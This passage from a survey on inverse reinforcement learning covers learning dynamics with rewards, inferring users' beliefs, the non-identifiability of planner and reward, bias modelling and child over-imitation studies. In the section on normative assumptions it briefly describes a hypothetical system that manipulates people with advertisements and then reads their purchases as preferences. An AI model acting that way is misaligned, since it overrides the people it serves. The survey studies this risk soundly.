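Counting the recorded transitions tells a learner nothing about actions that the teacher avoids. Herman and colleagues therefore estimate the reward and the dynamics together, in a method they call simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics (SERD):

1. Count the recorded transitions to get a first estimate of the dynamics.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation with the current reward and dynamics, which gives a predicted policy.
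3. Calculate how a small change in each parameter would change that policy.
4. Adjust all the parameters to make the recorded actions and transitions more probable, and return to step 2.

Both the teacher's choices and the observed transitions are evidence about the dynamics. If a teacher walks a long way around a forest that lies on the direct route, the forest is probably hard to cross, even if no demonstration shows anyone entering it.

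The general version has separate parameters for the teacher's beliefs and the real dynamics. In the experiments, however, Herman and colleagues assumed that the expert knew the real dynamics, so one set of parameters described both. They also limited the reward to two features, the brightness of the satellite image and whether the agent had reached its goal. All forest shared one set of dynamics and all open ground another, which left 45 transition parameters for the whole map.

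With simulated experts, SERD needed far fewer demonstrations to predict the expert's behaviour well than maximum causal entropy IRL with counted transitions did. It also estimated the dynamics more accurately. SERD again made the best predictions when the learned reward and dynamics were applied to a different satellite image.

Assuming that the expert is right about the dynamics would mislead the robot in the rug example. Suppose C is true, and the robot crosses the rug many times without slipping. It will learn that the rug is firm. Because it assumes the person believes this too, it can no longer explain the detour by a fear of slipping, and the only explanation left is that the person dislikes stepping on the rug. The robot therefore becomes more confident of the wrong target as its knowledge of the floor improves.

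*Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013) avoids estimating the dynamics. Its method assumes that the reward and the value Q are both weighted sums of known features. It compares each recorded state and action with the next one in the same recording to work out what values any given reward weights would produce. It then looks for the reward weights that make the recorded actions most probable. A second version skips the reward and fits the values directly to the actions.

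They tested both versions on blackjack and two other problems, against methods that were given the dynamics. Their algorithms beat most of these methods, although one that builds its own features did better on a problem with many features. But their aim was to find better policies for the task the teacher was already doing. A learner that never estimates the dynamics has no model of them to update when the environment changes. The recorded outcomes also show only what happened to the teacher, which may differ from what the teacher expected.

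### Working out a person's beliefs in order to help

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* treats a person's mistakes as useful information. People playing an unfamiliar video game may have a sensible goal but press the wrong buttons because they misjudge how the game works. If an assistant can work out what they expected a button to do, it can produce that result for them.

The method first learns the person's beliefs from tasks with known rewards. It looks for the believed dynamics that make the recorded actions most probable, with the soft Bellman equation linking the beliefs to the actions. When the person later plays without telling the assistant their goal, the assistant takes each button press, uses the believed dynamics to predict the state the person wants to reach next, and chooses the action that comes closest to it under the real dynamics. In symbols, if the person presses a_h in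 state s, the assistant chooses the action a that minimises

KL( p_T(s′ | s, a_h) ‖ p(s′ | s, a) )

where KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The person's beliefs are used to interpret the button press, and the real dynamics to choose the response.

A single task isn't enough to identify the person's beliefs. If someone only ever tries to reach one target, the learner can explain any of their actions by supposing that they think every button leads straight there. The researchers suggest two remedies. One is to record the person doing several tasks, because the same beliefs have to explain all of them. The other is to assume that the person expects only outcomes that some real action could produce, as if they had mixed up the buttons. The method also assumes that the person's beliefs don't change, which is more plausible once they have had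 some practice.

In one simulation, a user moved around a grid of 49 squares with scrambled controls. Estimates of the user's beliefs about the controls became more accurate with more tasks, and they were better when the scrambling was the same across the grid than when it varied. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed to infer this user's reward under the assumption that the user knew the real controls, but it recovered an accurate reward when it used the beliefs learned from the earlier tasks. A variant of SERD that learned the reward and the beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

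The study with people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. Twelve participants played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in varying order. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task. To represent what players might believe, the researchers drew 100 random settings of the game's physics, including its speed and engine power, and looked for those under which the recorded play was closest to optimal. Each participant's assistant learned from the unassisted play of earlier participants.

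The participants played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and their actions made most sense in a slower version of the game. Assistance significantly raised their rate of successful landings and significantly lowered their crash rate. The spacecraft's average speed fell by 30%. On a seven-point scale, participants' agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement that their actions were carried out rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not a significant change. They apparently distinguished between having a button press obeyed and getting the result they wanted from it.

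These results show that the inferred dynamics were useful, but they are weaker evidence of what the players believed. Someone who understands gravity perfectly but reacts slowly may also play as though the game were slower. The researchers similarly suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too demanding. The study compared the assistant only with no assistance, so an assistant that simply slowed the spacecraft might also have helped.

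### Learning the dynamics from the teacher

When the teacher knows the environment well, the learner can use the teacher's choices to find out how the environment works. This is the reverse of IRL, which usually takes the dynamics as given. Suppose the robot knows that the person at the door wants only speed and is right about the rug. It doesn't know whether the rug is firm or whether each attempt to step onto one of its squares has a one-half chance of failing. A detour has probability 0.12 if the rug is firm and 0.73 if it isn't, so seeing one raises the probability that the rug isn't firm from 0.5 to 0.86, even though nobody has stepped on it.

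Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks*, built a method called Behavior Aware Modeling (BAM) around this idea. A hospital robot, for instance, needs to learn whether someone pushing a trolley will make way for it, without blocking the corridor to find out. BAM assumes that the teacher's model of the dynamics is correct. It learns several tasks in the same environment, with a separate cost function for each and one shared dynamics model. Like SERD, it fits the teacher's actions and the observed transitions together, but it also uses positive and negative feedback. The learner alternates between improving the cost functions and improving the dynamics model, which the researchers found more reliable than changing both at once.

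The dynamics are easier to identify when several tasks share them. In one environment, a wall with a single doorway separates the starting area from four possible goals. Good demonstrations never touch the wall, but they all go through the doorway, whatever the goal. BAM can explain this with one wall that affects all four tasks. An IRL learner that models the dynamics only from observed transitions has to explain it separately in each task's cost function. In another environment, a farm robot can carry a plough, a sprinkler or a harvester. The teacher makes a detour to fetch the plough before entering an unploughed field, so BAM can infer that the other two implements wouldn't work there.

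Loftin and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk to train agents in four such environments. Of the 129 people who began, 58 finished. Each of those 58 taught one agent with each of three methods in two environments. The table shows how many agents reached at least 80% of the best possible performance.

| Environment | Sessions per method | BAM | IRL with observed transitions | Behavioural cloning |
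|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 27 | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Doorway | 27 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Two fields | 31 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Three fields | 31 | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 116 | 57 | 34 | 7 |

BAM's overall advantage at this level was statistically significant. In the doorway environment, it succeeded about as rarely as the others, but its successful sessions took an average of 218 actions, compared with 441 for IRL. These averages come from only five and four sessions, respectively. In simulations, BAM's advantage shrank in most environments when the agents could practise the tasks, because they could then discover many of the missing transitions.

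The rug poses a problem for BAM even if the teacher is right about the dynamics. Someone who wants to keep a rug clean avoids it on every errand, just as they would avoid a wall. A learner that attributes any regularity across tasks to the dynamics may mistake the rug for an obstacle. Loftin and colleagues compared BAM with a version of IRL that had an additional cost function shared by all the tasks, which could represent such a dislike. This version usually did little better than ordinary IRL, and it did worse in an environment with changing gravity. But the simulated teachers cared only about reaching their goals, so they had no lasting dislike for the shared cost function to represent.

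If the teacher wrongly believes that the rug is slippery, a BAM robot may learn the same mistake. BAM also learns from observed transitions, so the robot could correct the mistake by crossing the rug. But a robot that always takes the route it thinks is best will avoid the rug, so it may never get that experience.

### When more feedback doesn't help

An inaccurate model of the dynamics also affects learning from preferences, where a person compares two recordings and picks the better one. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, calculate how far the resulting errors can spread. Their learner infers the state from noisy observations, using learned models of the dynamics and of how observations depend on the state, and then fits a reward function to the person's preferences.

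Suppose a robot uses a position sensor to observe walks, and its model misplaces the edge of the rug by one square. The owner prefers a walk that passes just beside the rug to one that crosses its edge. The robot may conclude that the first walk touched the rug and the second did not, and so learn that stepping on the rug is good. More comparisons of the same kind would only make it more confident in this wrong conclusion.

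Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the error in the reward weights is

√(d / N) + T ε / √ζ + R √ζ

Here d is the number of features, N the number of comparisons, T the length of each recording and R a limit on the size of the weights. The average error in the inferred states is at most ε, and ζ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. More comparisons shrink only the first term. With the value of ζ that Zolnouri and Cayci choose, the other two terms shrink roughly in proportion to √ε, so halving them requires a model that reduces ε to a quarter of its size. Extra comparisons stop being worthwhile once N is of the order of 1/ε. The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so the actual error may be smaller.

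The model's errors could also build up over a long recording, since each inferred state depends on the one before. To limit this, the proof requires

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

where κ_P is the smallest overlap between the distributions of next states when the same action is taken in two different states, and κ_Φ is the corresponding overlap for observations. The expected error in the inferred state is then never more than 1/(1 − α) times a limit on the error that the model adds at each step. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, for example, α is 0.5 and the factor is 2. On a firm floor, however, the same step from two distant squares never ends on the same square, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1. The guarantee then doesn't apply, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition may be too strict for environments with little randomness. Their experiments were synthetic and agreed with the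 bound.

Their analysis concerns errors in the learner's model and assumes that the person's preferences reflect what a correct model would infer from each recording. It therefore doesn't cover raters who see only part of what happened or are wrong about the dynamics. For example, if an owner prefers the walk around the rug because they think the rug is slippery, the robot could still infer that the owner dislikes the rug, even if the robot's own model is accurate.

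## What if the teacher does not act rationally?

The person who walks around the rug may know that it isn't slippery and not mind stepping on it. They may walk around it only out of habit, because a table used to stand there. If the learner's model of the teacher allows only for wishes, beliefs and random error, the learner will attribute the habit to one of those.

People depart from rationality in many other systematic ways. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the student is noisily rational can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. A learner that assumes the student gives too much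 weight to the near future might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so the student can do it again.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, so it contains all of the teacher's skill, biases and habits:

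π = p(R)

The learner must infer the teacher's reward function R from its policy π, but the planner p, which maps R to π, is also unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already has a full description of the environment and the teacher's policy in every state, so more demonstrations would add no information. Any pair (p, R) that produces π therefore remains possible.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models a teacher as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into a policy. It proves that any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the teacher's policy π, because a planner could return π whatever the reward is. For example, someone who walks around a rug every day could want it as dirty as possible, if their planner ignores what they want.

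Three "degenerate" pairs fit any policy. The first combines a reward of zero everywhere with the planner that ignores rewards. The second uses a reward, R_π, that is 1 for the action the teacher takes in each state and 0 for every other action, with a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The third combines the reward −R_π with a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

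The same reversal works for the true pair. Let −p be the planner that, given any reward, does what p would do given the negative of that reward. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. A person who plans well and wants a clean rug behaves exactly like a person who wants a dirty rug and plans as badly as possible. The table shows what a robot would do if it accepted each explanation and then competently pursued the reward in that explanation.

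| Explanation of the detour | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Wants a clean rug and plans well | Keeps off the rug |
| Wants a dirty rug and always does the opposite of what would help | Walks on the rug as much as possible |
| Wants nothing and walks this way regardless | Has no reason to prefer any route |
| Wants to take exactly these steps, and does | Repeats the person's steps |
| Wants to avoid exactly these steps, and always fails | Does anything except what the person does |

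Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how much is at stake. Whatever policy the robot follows, at least one candidate reward function makes its loss half as large as the largest loss possible under any policy and any candidate. Bayesian inference doesn't avoid the problem, because the probability of the behaviour given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. The learner can't calculate this without deciding in advance how probable each planner is.

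### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often have too many explanations for their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. The explanations in the table look contrived, so one might expect them to need long programs. The argument that they don't has three steps:

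1. Anyone who has a program for a pair that fits can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has a program for the policy can build each of the degenerate pairs with very little extra code. The tailor-made reward, for example, only has to check whether an action is the one the policy takes.
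3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits can be.

The reversed version of the true pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the true pair.

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program of all. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can express the operations above briefly, but there is no agreed definition. Explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can also differ in length by a constant number of bits. A common simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit of program, so a ten-bit difference would still make one explanation about a thousand times more probable than another. The proofs don't show which explanation such a difference would favor, only that it is not guaranteed to be the true one.

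Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy already contains such details, so including them in the planner doesn't show that the true pair is more complex than the policy.

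Their better argument is that separating preferences from mistakes requires information that isn't in the policy. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and people sometimes change their minds about which choice in a puzzle is rational. Any separation therefore partly reflects who made it. Even if the conjecture is false and the true pair is among the simplest, its reversed version is nearly as simple.

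Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time as well as program length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but probably not mixtures of them.

### Why the floor is easier

A robot learning how a floor behaves also has more than one model that fits its observations. The rug may always grip, or it may grip until next Tuesday and be slippery from then on. The robot has good reason to prefer the simpler model, and if that model is wrong, the robot will slip on Tuesday and can correct it. It needs to rely on simplicity only until it has data that distinguishes the models.

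The true planner-reward pair and its reversal make the same predictions in every house, so a robot that only needs to predict where the person will step can use either. But if the robot keeps the reward and replaces the person's planner with a better one, the two rewards lead to opposite actions.

Information from inside the teacher's head might help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one unlikely hand could beat hers. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to lose to flatter him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning hand. Her reward function in the first case is the negative of her reward function in the second.

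If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But the observer would need to know what each part of the code represents, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. The observer could also watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but would still need assumptions about her to interpret what she does.

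### Assumptions from outside

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that people's actions usually make some sense given their goals, which would rule out the explanation that someone wants a dirty rug but always fails to get it. Another might be that people care more about results, such as a clean rug, than about particular steps, which would count against the tailor-made reward.

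Weak assumptions like these rule out the absurd explanations but leave many ordinary ones. Earlier calculations explained a detour on 95% of walks by a penalty of 4.94 for crossing the rug. If habit also pulls the person towards the detour with a strength h, the behaviour shows only that

penalty + h = 4.94

Going around the rug takes two extra steps, so a robot that knows the rug is safe should cross it if the penalty is less than 2, which means h is greater than 2.94. The robot can't learn h from the walks, so it can't tell from them whether to follow the person or ignore them.

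Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point without relying on simplicity in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open. Predicting people more accurately only helps the learner imitate them. To do better than they do, it needs a model of their mistakes. That model determines which parts of their behaviour to keep, and he doubts it is any easier to write down than a full description of human behaviour.

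Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are approximately rational and a simple model of their errors is good enough. The success of IRL in Google Maps fits this exception. He doesn't expect the same approach to work for designing a city or running a company. He also suggests that cognitive science might one day show that the question of what a person really wants is not well defined.

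A mistaken assumption about the planner is more dangerous if the learner can influence the teacher. A system might show someone manipulative advertisements, see them buy the products and conclude that they like them. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves that function badly. In their model, a system that assigns even a small probability to an easily satisfied reward function may expect to gain by making the person pursue it.

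### Modelling a bias explicitly

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to model particular biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is a constant, which can reverse someone's preferences as they get closer to a temptation.

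For example, let k be 1, and suppose a vegetarian café is worth 10 to someone and a donut shop is worth 6. At the start of their walk, the donut shop is three steps away and the café is five. The donut shop's discounted value is 6/4 = 1.5 and the café's is 10/6 ≈ 1.7, so they head for the café. Two steps later, the donut shop's value has risen to 6/2 = 3 and the café's only to 10/4 = 2.5, so they stop for a donut. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this change of mind, whereas a "sophisticated" one does and may take a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

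The learner considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and levels of random error, and calculates how probable the recorded walks would be under each. In one test, the simulated person went to the donut shop twice and to the café once, after a detour around the shop. A learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as random error. The full model, with hyperbolic discounting, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café.

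Evans and colleagues also showed these three walks to 50 people, of whom 54% thought the person preferred the café. They describe this as agreement with the model, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with an even split. Another experiment supports the model better. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area, and showed them earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. These participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for a walk that ended at the donut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best one for the long detour. Other participants, who weren't given this background, more often explained the walks by preferences or false beliefs.

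The experiments test whether the model interprets behaviour as people do, but people may make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues accept that the field needs other standards. The method also works only for biases that someone has thought to include. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues) models another human limitation, which is that people plan a little, act, and then plan again. Its learner can infer a goal even from actions that fail to achieve it.

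### Learning the bias from many tasks

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of specifying it. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so that one planner has to explain many policies. This isn't enough by itself, because a reversed planner would explain all of those policies too. They therefore tested two additional assumptions:

- The learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. It learns the planner from those and uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
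- The person is close to rational. The learner starts with a neural network trained to imitate a perfectly rational planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

They simulated 12 kinds of teacher in small grid worlds. Six made no random errors: a rational teacher, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and two hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a robot would collect if it planned perfectly using the reward it had inferred.

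| Method | Average over 12 teachers | Rational teacher | Noisily rational teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes a rational teacher | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network that assumes a noisily rational teacher | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Planner learned from a rational starting point | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Planner learned with neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
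| Exact planning algorithm instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

The version with neither assumption illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because it predicted the teachers' actions best but inferred almost useless rewards. Its accuracy in new mazes was higher than any other method's for all 12 teachers, at 62 to 73%, compared with 56 to 64% for the version that started from a rational planner.

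Shah and colleagues concluded that, in the two versions that worked, the benefit of learning a bias was smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. The results for the six teachers without random error support this, because the exact algorithm did best with each of them, including those with a bias. But the exact algorithm did very badly with some of the noisy teachers, and its overall average was well below that of either learned planner. The experiments used 8,000 complete policies from each simulated teacher, far more than a household robot could get from its owner. Real people may also have different biases in different tasks.

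### When irrational behaviour reveals more

A teacher's biases can help a learner that understands them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver about to merge into another lane. A driver who plans far ahead merges in the same way whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake if they care about speed and merges normally if they don't. The short-sighted driver drives worse, but a learner that knows they are short-sighted can tell from their behaviour whether they care about speed.

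In a simulation with four possible preferences, Chan and colleagues found that watching a driver who planned three steps ahead gave the learner about half of the information it needed to identify the driver's preference. This fell to 40% for a driver who planned five steps ahead and to almost nothing for one who planned seven.

They also prove that in some cases a perfectly rational teacher reveals nothing while a noisily rational one reveals everything. This can happen when the learner already knows which option the teacher prefers but not how strongly, because only a noisily rational teacher's choices show the strength of a preference.

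Chan and colleagues tested eight biases in 20 small random environments, and seven of them made the teacher's behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. They compared each bias at its most helpful strength, so the results show that biases can help, but not that people's actual biases do. The learner also knew exactly which bias the teacher had.

When the learner wrongly assumed that a biased teacher was noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't see a large one farther away. A learner that assumes they considered both will infer that the small one is nearly as good. But the learner often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. It also did better even when it mistook one kind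 of short-sightedness for another.

### How accurate does the teacher model have to be?

Suppose crossing the rug carries a penalty of 12, so a noisily rational person would almost never cross it, but this person does so absent-mindedly on one walk in a hundred. A learner that doesn't model absent-mindedness can explain these crossings only by a weaker dislike of crossing the rug, so it estimates the penalty as 2 + log 99, or about 6.6. It would reach the same estimate if the true penalty were 100. A robot using this estimate would cross the rug to save seven steps, although the person wouldn't want it to.

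In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that an arbitrarily small error in the teacher model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Their proof covers continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. They construct a teacher who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but is slightly more or less likely to take the exact actions in the recording. They consider such a teacher unlikely in practice, because the deviations have to match the recording.

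They also prove a more encouraging result:

E[ ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × E[ KL( π_true ‖ π_model ) ]

Here θ is the parameters of the reward function, and the KL divergence measures how much the teacher's real behaviour differs from the model's prediction. Improving the model therefore lowers the upper limit on the error. The result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as θ changes, with a curvature of at least c, for both the real teacher and the model.

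The guarantee is useful only if c is not too small. For a noisily rational person choosing between the two routes, c is about 0.2 if the penalty must lie between 1 and 3, so the expected squared error is at most about ten times the divergence. Behaviour hardly changes once the penalty is large, so if the penalty can be as high as 12, c falls to about 0.00005 and the factor rises from ten to about 44,000. The absent-minded person doesn't meet the condition at all, because their probability of crossing never falls below one in a hundred.

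In experiments with grid worlds and the Lunar Lander game, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model of the teacher did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This held both for simulated biases and for a bias derived from people's play. But they measured errors in the reward's parameters, and they point out that in some environments a small error in the parameters could lead to very different behaviour.

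Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* analyses the usual models of perfectly and noisily rational teachers and concludes that very mild errors in these models can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound, because that bound doesn't cover every teacher and can be very loose. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines the exact conditions under which each model tolerates an error.

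Most of this work treats the teacher's planner as fixed, but people improve with practice. Suppose someone who has just moved in crosses the rug on 10 of their first 20 walks, discovers how hard it is to clean, and crosses it on only one of the next 20. The inferred penalty is about 3 from all 40 walks, but 4.94 from the last 20 alone. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies teachers like this. In one model, the teacher gradually becomes noisily rational, and in the other, the teacher has "no regret", which usually means that their average loss compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. For each model, the paper either proves guarantees for methods of inferring the reward or shows that no such guarantee is possible.

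## Is the action a means to a result, or the thing to be done?

Even a teacher who makes no mistakes can be hard to interpret, because they may care about an action's result or about the action itself. The person who walks around the rug may only want to keep it clean. But if it is a prayer rug, they may think it wrong to step on it even in clean socks. A robot that keeps the rug clean another way does what the person wants in the first case but not in the second. Children face the same ambiguity when they watch an adult do something puzzling.

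### Lamps and puzzle boxes

In a 2002 experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, and others while she held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the first group pressed the lamp with their own heads, compared with 21% of the second. The researchers concluded that infants consider whether an action is a sensible way to reach a goal. Holding the blanket explains why the adult used her head, but if her hands were free, she must have had some other reason.

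Later experiments cast doubt on this interpretation. Paulus and colleagues (2011) argued that infants copy a movement only if they can match it to one they can make themselves. Infants put their hands on the table for support when they lean forward, so an adult whose hands are also on the table is easier to match. Beisert and colleagues (2012) argued that the blanket was a distraction, and they reversed the result by changing how eye-catching the surroundings were.

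Older children copy actions that plainly achieve nothing, which psychologists call over-imitation. In 2005, Horner and Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which had no effect, and then used an opening lower down. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both steps. When it was transparent, the chimpanzees usually skipped the useless step, but the children still copied both. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), bonobos and orangutans also drop actions they recognise as irrelevant.

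Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argued that children copy useless actions because they mistake them for causes. Many everyday objects work in ways a child cannot see, so it usually helps to assume that whatever an adult deliberately does to an unfamiliar object is necessary.

To test this, they first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless actions. An experimenter might tap a jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur. He then asked which actions he "had to do" and which were "silly", and praised correct answers. Next, he took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again including a useless step, and left the child alone to get the turtle in any way they liked. The odds that a child would perform the useless step were about 147, 22 and 5 times higher for the three objects used than among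 62 children who had not watched him. Children who did best in the training were just as likely to copy as the rest.

The children kept copying when they thought the experiment was over. The experimenter pretended to be in a hurry and asked each child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying did not fall significantly for two of the three objects. For the third, it fell but was still about four times as common as among children who had seen no demonstration. In another experiment, he warned 29 new children that he might do something silly and told them to leave it out. The warning made no significant difference, but the test could easily have missed a moderate effect because there were so few children, split between two objects.

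The children did not copy every detail. One useless step was to rotate a metal basket by an awkward handle. Of the children who saw him use that handle and copied the rotation, 78% found an easier way to turn the basket. Lyons and colleagues take this as evidence that children were trying to be efficient and believed that the basket had to turn. But the children could equally have believed that turning the basket was part of the proper procedure. The warning to do only the things they "have to do" is ambiguous in the same way, since people have to do some things because of how objects work and others because of a rule.

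### A cause or a norm

In 2011, Kenward and colleagues proposed that children learn a norm, meaning a standard for what one ought to do. Most of the five-year-olds they questioned did not describe a useless action as necessary for reaching the goal, although most did say this of a comparable action that really was necessary. A third explanation is that children copy in order to bond with the person they are watching. The three accounts make different predictions about a child who sees someone else skip the useless step:

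| Account | Why the child copies the useless step | If someone skips it and still gets the toy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Believes it helps to release the toy | Should be surprised, and may stop copying it |
| Social bonding | Wants to be like the demonstrator | Has no particular reason to object |
| Norm | Believes it is part of the right way to do this | Should object |

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) explain the last prediction by noting that a norm applies to everyone, including people uninvolved in the demonstration. *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative* (2012) tested it with a puppet that left out the useless action. Most of the children protested, some even after the puppet had reached the goal. The results of Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) also favoured norms as the explanation over causal confusion or bonding.

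Other evidence counts against a purely causal explanation. Schleihauf and colleagues (2020) showed 107 children aged five and six an inefficient way to open a box, then an efficient way, then the inefficient one again. The children copied whichever they had just seen, so they went back to the useless steps after using a method that worked without them. It made no difference whether a person or a humanoid robot gave the demonstration. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62% of the children copied a useless action at least once, and those who did rated such actions as less sensible than the other children did.

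But over-imitation also occurs without social contact. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, people did not know they were in an experiment. After seeing a demonstration, 84 out of 100 performed the irrelevant actions, compared with 18 out of 121 who had not seen one. According to the paper, this is hard to explain socially and consistent with a habit of copying everything. However, people also follow norms when alone, so the result is weaker evidence against the norm account than against the bonding account.

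Recent reviews do not settle on a single cause of over-imitation, and Keupp and colleagues describe a growing consensus that it has several sides. *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’* found that six- and seven-year-olds copied an inefficient method more when the box was opaque and when they knew that someone had taught the demonstrator. Children could plausibly mistake a useless action for a necessary one when the mechanism is hidden, but if they can see that the action does nothing, a norm more easily explains their protests. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children’s Acquisition and Application of Norms*, favour the norm explanation and add that children leave out the useless step when the point of the activity is efficiency.

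### How children tell a norm from a regularity

A learner that accepts norms too readily will infer norms that don't exist. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe an experiment in which three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take junk out of a bag and push a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. The children copied this, and they protested when someone else used the objects differently. They did not do so if the stranger had marked the action as an accident. Schmidt and Rakoczy call this readiness to infer norms "promiscuous normativity" and suggest that it helps children learn the many conventions around them.

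This makes protest a less reliable guide to the demonstrator's target. Protest shows that the child has inferred a norm, but the stranger with the snail shell wasn't following one. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, reports that children aged 4 to 13 who learned that a group usually listens to one kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to another. Adults also tend to rate common behaviour as more justifiable. She takes this as evidence against an inborn mechanism specialised for norms, since such a mechanism should separate what people usually do from what they ought to do.

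Children can still make the distinction in some settings. In a study that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, three-year-olds heard someone comment on another person's actions. If the commentator described the action wrongly, the children corrected the commentator. If the commentator gave an instruction and the other person didn't follow it, the children corrected that person instead. The detective's record and the shopping list in Anscombe's example differ in the same way.

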